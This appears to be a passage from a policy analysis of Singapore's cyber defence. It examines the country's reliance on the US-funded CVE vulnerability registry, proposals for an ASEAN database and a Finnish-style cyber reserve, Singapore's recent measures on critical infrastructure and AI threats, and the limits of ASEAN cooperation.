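Singapore depends on other countries for information about software flaws as well as for the software itself. Hemrajani gives her most detailed advice on this in her September 2025 commentary with Davis Zheng about the CVE registry, which the US government funds. Her Finland commentary deals with a domestic shortage of people who could help an operator through a long attack.

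### The registry and the funding scare

Hemrajani and Zheng compare CVE identifiers to vehicle registration numbers, without which the police could not keep track of cars. An identifier lets a software maker, a regulator and a network engineer in another country know they are talking about the same flaw. The registry is also free, so an organisation with no researchers of its own can read the same list as a large company or a powerful state.

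In April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its federal funding for the registry would lapse the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the programme, extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* explains that CISA used an option in a $57.8 million contract whose options ran only to March 2026.

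Hemrajani and Zheng blamed President Trump's cuts to federal spending. In the revised essay that RSIS printed in January 2026, they added two other signs of shrinking US support. A federal law on sharing cyber threat data had lapsed during a government shutdown, and Washington had stopped supporting a centre that shares threat intelligence among state and local governments. They concluded that the rest of the world needs its own regional capabilities.

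They consider two new hosts for the registry and doubt both. They argue that the United Nations is a poor fit because the registry relies more on companies and private individuals than on governments to contribute research. They object to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, on grounds of cost and administration. This second objection is weaker because any new host, including a group of ASEAN states, would face both problems. They do not discuss a body modelled on ICANN, which does not rely on governments alone and on whose board Hemrajani served.

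In September 2025, CISA argued that it should keep responsibility for the registry and that private owners would have conflicts of interest. A new host would therefore have to win US agreement or start a rival list.

Hemrajani and Zheng think Singapore is too small to build its own vulnerability database, because its researchers could not find enough flaws to fill a useful one. They propose that Singapore help host a decentralised database, with copies in partner countries such as the other ASEAN members. They expect this to keep the data available at all times, spread the cost of maintenance and build confidence between governments.

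### Following one flaw

With such a database, for example, a researcher in Kuala Lumpur who found a flaw in a router used by telecoms operators across the region could send proof to CSA, which would give the flaw a CVE number. The router's maker would prepare a patch, and the entry would appear in the registry. An engineer at a Singapore operator could read it, find the same model in the company's inventory, then test and install the patch. The ASEAN mirror would copy the entry, so the engineer could still read it if the main site were down.

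Suppose US funding had ended a week before she found the flaw. Existing records would have stayed online at GitHub, a site for sharing code, but new entries would have stopped, according to CPO Magazine. The mirror would contain the records up to that week, which were already safe on GitHub, but nothing about the router. Old records are still useful, since many networks contain equipment that nobody has patched for years. But the revised essay's warning about AI concerns new flaws, and a mirror alone does not help with those.

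To supply new entries, whoever ran an ASEAN database would have to receive reports, decide whether two of them describe the same flaw, and issue numbers that people elsewhere recognise. Hemrajani and Zheng may have had this in mind when they called the database "cooperative", but they do not say who would do the work. Pooling the region's research would help with the problem of size, but it would not make software companies in California or Shenzhen report their flaws to ASEAN.

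Separate numbering also has a drawback. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* warns that if the system fragments, defenders will have to work out for themselves which flaw an alert refers to. Some organisations prepared for a breakdown anyway. The Stack reported that Luxembourg's incident response centre launched a decentralised identifier scheme during the April scare. The security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them.

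ASEAN members could follow VulnCheck's example and agree that, during an outage, CSA would number and publish vulnerability reports from the region, then pass them to the main registry when it recovered. This would get the router flaw listed, which the mirror would not do.

### The registry since March 2026

The funding gap that Hemrajani and Zheng feared did not occur. The registry's advisory board heard on 21 January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and sources said the registry now had a protected line in CISA's budget. The revised essay, from the same month, still described the registry's future as "left hanging". Hemrajani and Zheng could hardly have known about the change, because the minutes of the meeting came out later.

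Their underlying worry remains, because MITRE has refused to show the contract to a member of the registry's own board, and a freedom of information request for it had not been answered by March. A government in Southeast Asia therefore cannot check how long the money will last. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that Congress has looked at a proposal to give the programme a more formal basis, but that officials warned rules could make it less able to adapt.

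The European Union's database, which opened in May 2025, is a weaker backup for Singapore than the essay implies. Hemrajani and Zheng name it beside the US registry as an international source Singapore would rely on, and in January they described their ASEAN proposal as similar to it. But as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, the European database is itself based on CVE identifiers, so it would probably suffer too if CVE numbering stopped. This dependence may change, as CSO Online reported early discussions about having the EU's Cyber Resilience Act refer to a European identifier instead of the CVE number. The EU's cybersecurity agency, however, says it remains committed to the CVE programme.

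The registry also faces a rapid rise in entries, a problem that more money may not solve. It had published over 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, or about 260 a day, and O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, gives a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year. She attributes the increase to AI-assisted research. AI is not the whole cause, though, because the growth began before today's models. Submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database, a related government service, rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*.

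More entries are useful only if defenders can match them to their own equipment. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records lack a machine-readable one. Without it, a scanner may not connect an entry to the operator's router, and no engineer can read 260 entries a day. A mirror would copy the incomplete records unchanged.

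A regional database could do more good by filling those gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends a single global catalogue to issue identifiers, with national or regional services built on top of it. An ASEAN service could flag entries that affect equipment its members use and flaws that attackers are already exploiting in the region. Members would still cooperate and share the cost, as Hemrajani and Zheng want, but the service would depend on the global catalogue for new entries.

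The US government has its own AI-powered project, Gold Eagle, for coordinating work on flaws. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts called the official promises overblown but said the project could help organisations decide what to patch first. If it succeeds, Singapore may come to depend on one more US service.

Hemrajani's pieces on Open RAN and cables are about dependence on physical equipment, not AI. Open RAN lets an operator mix suppliers, which makes it less dependent on any one of them but gives its engineers more products whose flaws they must track.

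### Finland's reservists and volunteers

Hemrajani and colleagues want a larger and more varied supply of people for Singapore's cyber defence. They take Finland as their model because it, like Singapore, has compulsory national service. Singapore already has a scheme that matches national servicemen's civilian skills to military jobs. It has redeployed more than 850 of them since 2022, but their jobs span over 20 fields, including counselling and legal services as well as digital work.

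Finland selects people with useful skills from its whole population and trains them for a national crisis. Its National Defence Training Association, known as MPK, also offers courses to volunteers from the public. Lawyers and communications staff take part in its cyber exercises alongside engineers. In January 2026 Finland raised the age limit for reservists to 65, so experienced people can stay longer.

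From this Hemrajani and colleagues draw five recommendations for Singapore:

- Choose national servicemen for cyber roles by tested skill instead of by degree.
- Encourage more women to take part in cyber defence.
- Give permanent residents less sensitive cyber jobs, perhaps through the armed forces' volunteer corps.
- Raise or remove the upper age limits for volunteers and reservists.
- Use national exercises to spot talented people and place them in a reserve.

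They also propose a Singaporean equivalent of MPK for cyber defence, which CSA and the armed forces' Digital and Intelligence Service would coordinate. It would keep a vetted reserve, retest people's skills periodically, and agree in advance with CII owners when reservists may come in, who supervises them and which systems they may touch. These agreements may be the most valuable part of the plan, because a skilled outsider who has never seen an operator's network can do little in the first days of an attack, and giving that person hurried access creates a new risk.

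Many of the best candidates for the reserve probably already work for CII owners or security firms. If an attacker hit all four telecoms operators at once, as UNC3886 did, each company would want to keep its own experts. Volunteers from outside the industry would add to the people available, but they would need more training. The commentary does not address this problem or give a target size or budget for the reserve. It also does not discuss AI, including which tasks software could take over and what reservists would need to learn about defending AI systems.

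Singapore already has highly skilled cyber defenders. Two weeks after the commentary came out, a joint team from Singapore and Latvia won Locked Shields, the NATO cyber centre's annual defence exercise, according to RSIS (2026). Close to 500 people from CSA, the armed forces and the 11 CII sectors took part in the 2025 Exercise Cyber Star. But an exercise lasts days, while Operation Cyber Guardian took more than eleven months, and the reserve is meant for attacks of that length.

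### What Singapore has done

The government has mostly chosen to demand more of CII owners. In March 2026 it announced that they must reach Level 5 of its Cyber Trust Mark certificate, the highest, by the end of 2027. Abdul Rahman and Chairunnisa (2026) explain in *Staying Ahead of Cyber Threats for a Secure Regional Cyberspace* that attackers increasingly get in through systems next to the critical ones. The certificate extends good practice beyond the designated systems to the rest of the company's network.

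The government also plans to give CII owners its own threat-detection systems and to share classified intelligence with them selectively. Unlike a public registry, this could help against zero-days, because an intelligence agency may know how a group behaves before anyone has identified the flaw it uses. The help goes only to organisations the government selects, whereas Hemrajani and Zheng value the registry because anyone can read it.

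In May the Commissioner of Cybersecurity sent an open letter about frontier AI to all CII owners. CSA has since begun specialised technical training for security staff in the CII sectors. This training builds capacity, as the Finland commentary recommends, but among people already in the job.

The July measures come closer to the commentary on AI agents, in which Hemrajani and Monteiro named boards among those who should share accountability. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* that Singapore now requires all board members of CII owners to be accountable for cybersecurity. Lee also reports plans for a binding code under which CII owners must make sure that their cloud providers have adequate safeguards. Such a code would let a small state put pressure on foreign suppliers by regulating their local customers. Singapore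 could do the same with suppliers of AI agents, though the problem of weak bargaining power would remain.

On 13 October Singapore announced a new cybersecurity strategy that includes a national service to block known malware and phishing sites (Chee, *Singapore refreshes cyber strategy with new national tool to block malware*, 2026). The government also intends to use the "best available" AI models for defence and to act earlier and at national scale (CNA, *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models*, 2026). A day later the government formed a task force on AI-enabled threats (CNA, *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026).

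Relying on the best models could create the same kind of dependence that worries Hemrajani about the registry. A foreign company or its government could exclude Singapore from a later release, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

None of these measures sets up a regional copy of the CVE registry or a volunteer cyber reserve. Where policy does overlap with her advice, there is no evidence that she influenced it. The telecoms attack and the new AI models were reason enough for the government to act.

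Gaurav Keerthi, a former deputy chief executive of CSA, would put the money elsewhere. In *Why Singapore's AI Push Needs a Cyber Layer* (2026), he argues that Singapore pays small firms to adopt AI tools they cannot secure. He cites a test by the security company Veracode in which 45% of AI-generated code introduced known flaws. He wants at least 10% of digital and AI grants reserved for security. His firm sells security services to small businesses, so it could profit from such a rule. But attackers do reach large institutions through small suppliers. A 2025 ransomware attack on a printing company exposed the data of more than 11,000 customers of two banks. A reserve that can help only CII owners would not have helped the printing company prevent that attack.

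### The limits of ASEAN cooperation

The ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team, which began work in Singapore in October 2024, could plausibly host an ASEAN database. It shares information and runs exercises, but it is strictly civilian and answers to the region's digital ministers. A separate centre for ASEAN's armed forces, also in Singapore, answers to the defence ministers and has its own channels for sharing unclassified threat data.

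In *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace* (2026), the RSIS researcher Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman explains why this division is hard to overcome. Civilian and military defenders may face the same attackers but work separately, because they lack trust in each other and describe cyberspace in different terms. ASEAN's members also differ widely in their resources and in how developed their defences are. He would link the civilian team with military response teams and make better use of existing channels, whereas Hemrajani and Zheng propose a new shared resource.

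He also wants ASEAN's armed forces to adopt the 11 UN norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace as a common framework. Governments can agree on these norms among themselves, so the proposal is consistent with Hemrajani and Zheng's doubts about a UN registry, which needs private researchers to send in their findings.

Lack of trust among ASEAN members would hinder some versions of their proposal much more than others. The CVE registry is public, so members could copy it without revealing anything to one another. Issuing new numbers is more sensitive, because whoever receives a report learns of the flaw before a patch exists and could use it to attack a neighbour. ASEAN could therefore agree most easily on copying the registry, but that version would also add the least.

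The regional service that annotates existing entries lies between the two. Members would have to disclose some information about the equipment they use, which could help an attacker, but not unpatched flaws. Singapore could propose the service when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. According to CSA (2026), ministers have already welcomed a cybersecurity cooperation strategy for 2026 to 2030 and called for closer work on ransomware, online scams and emerging technology.
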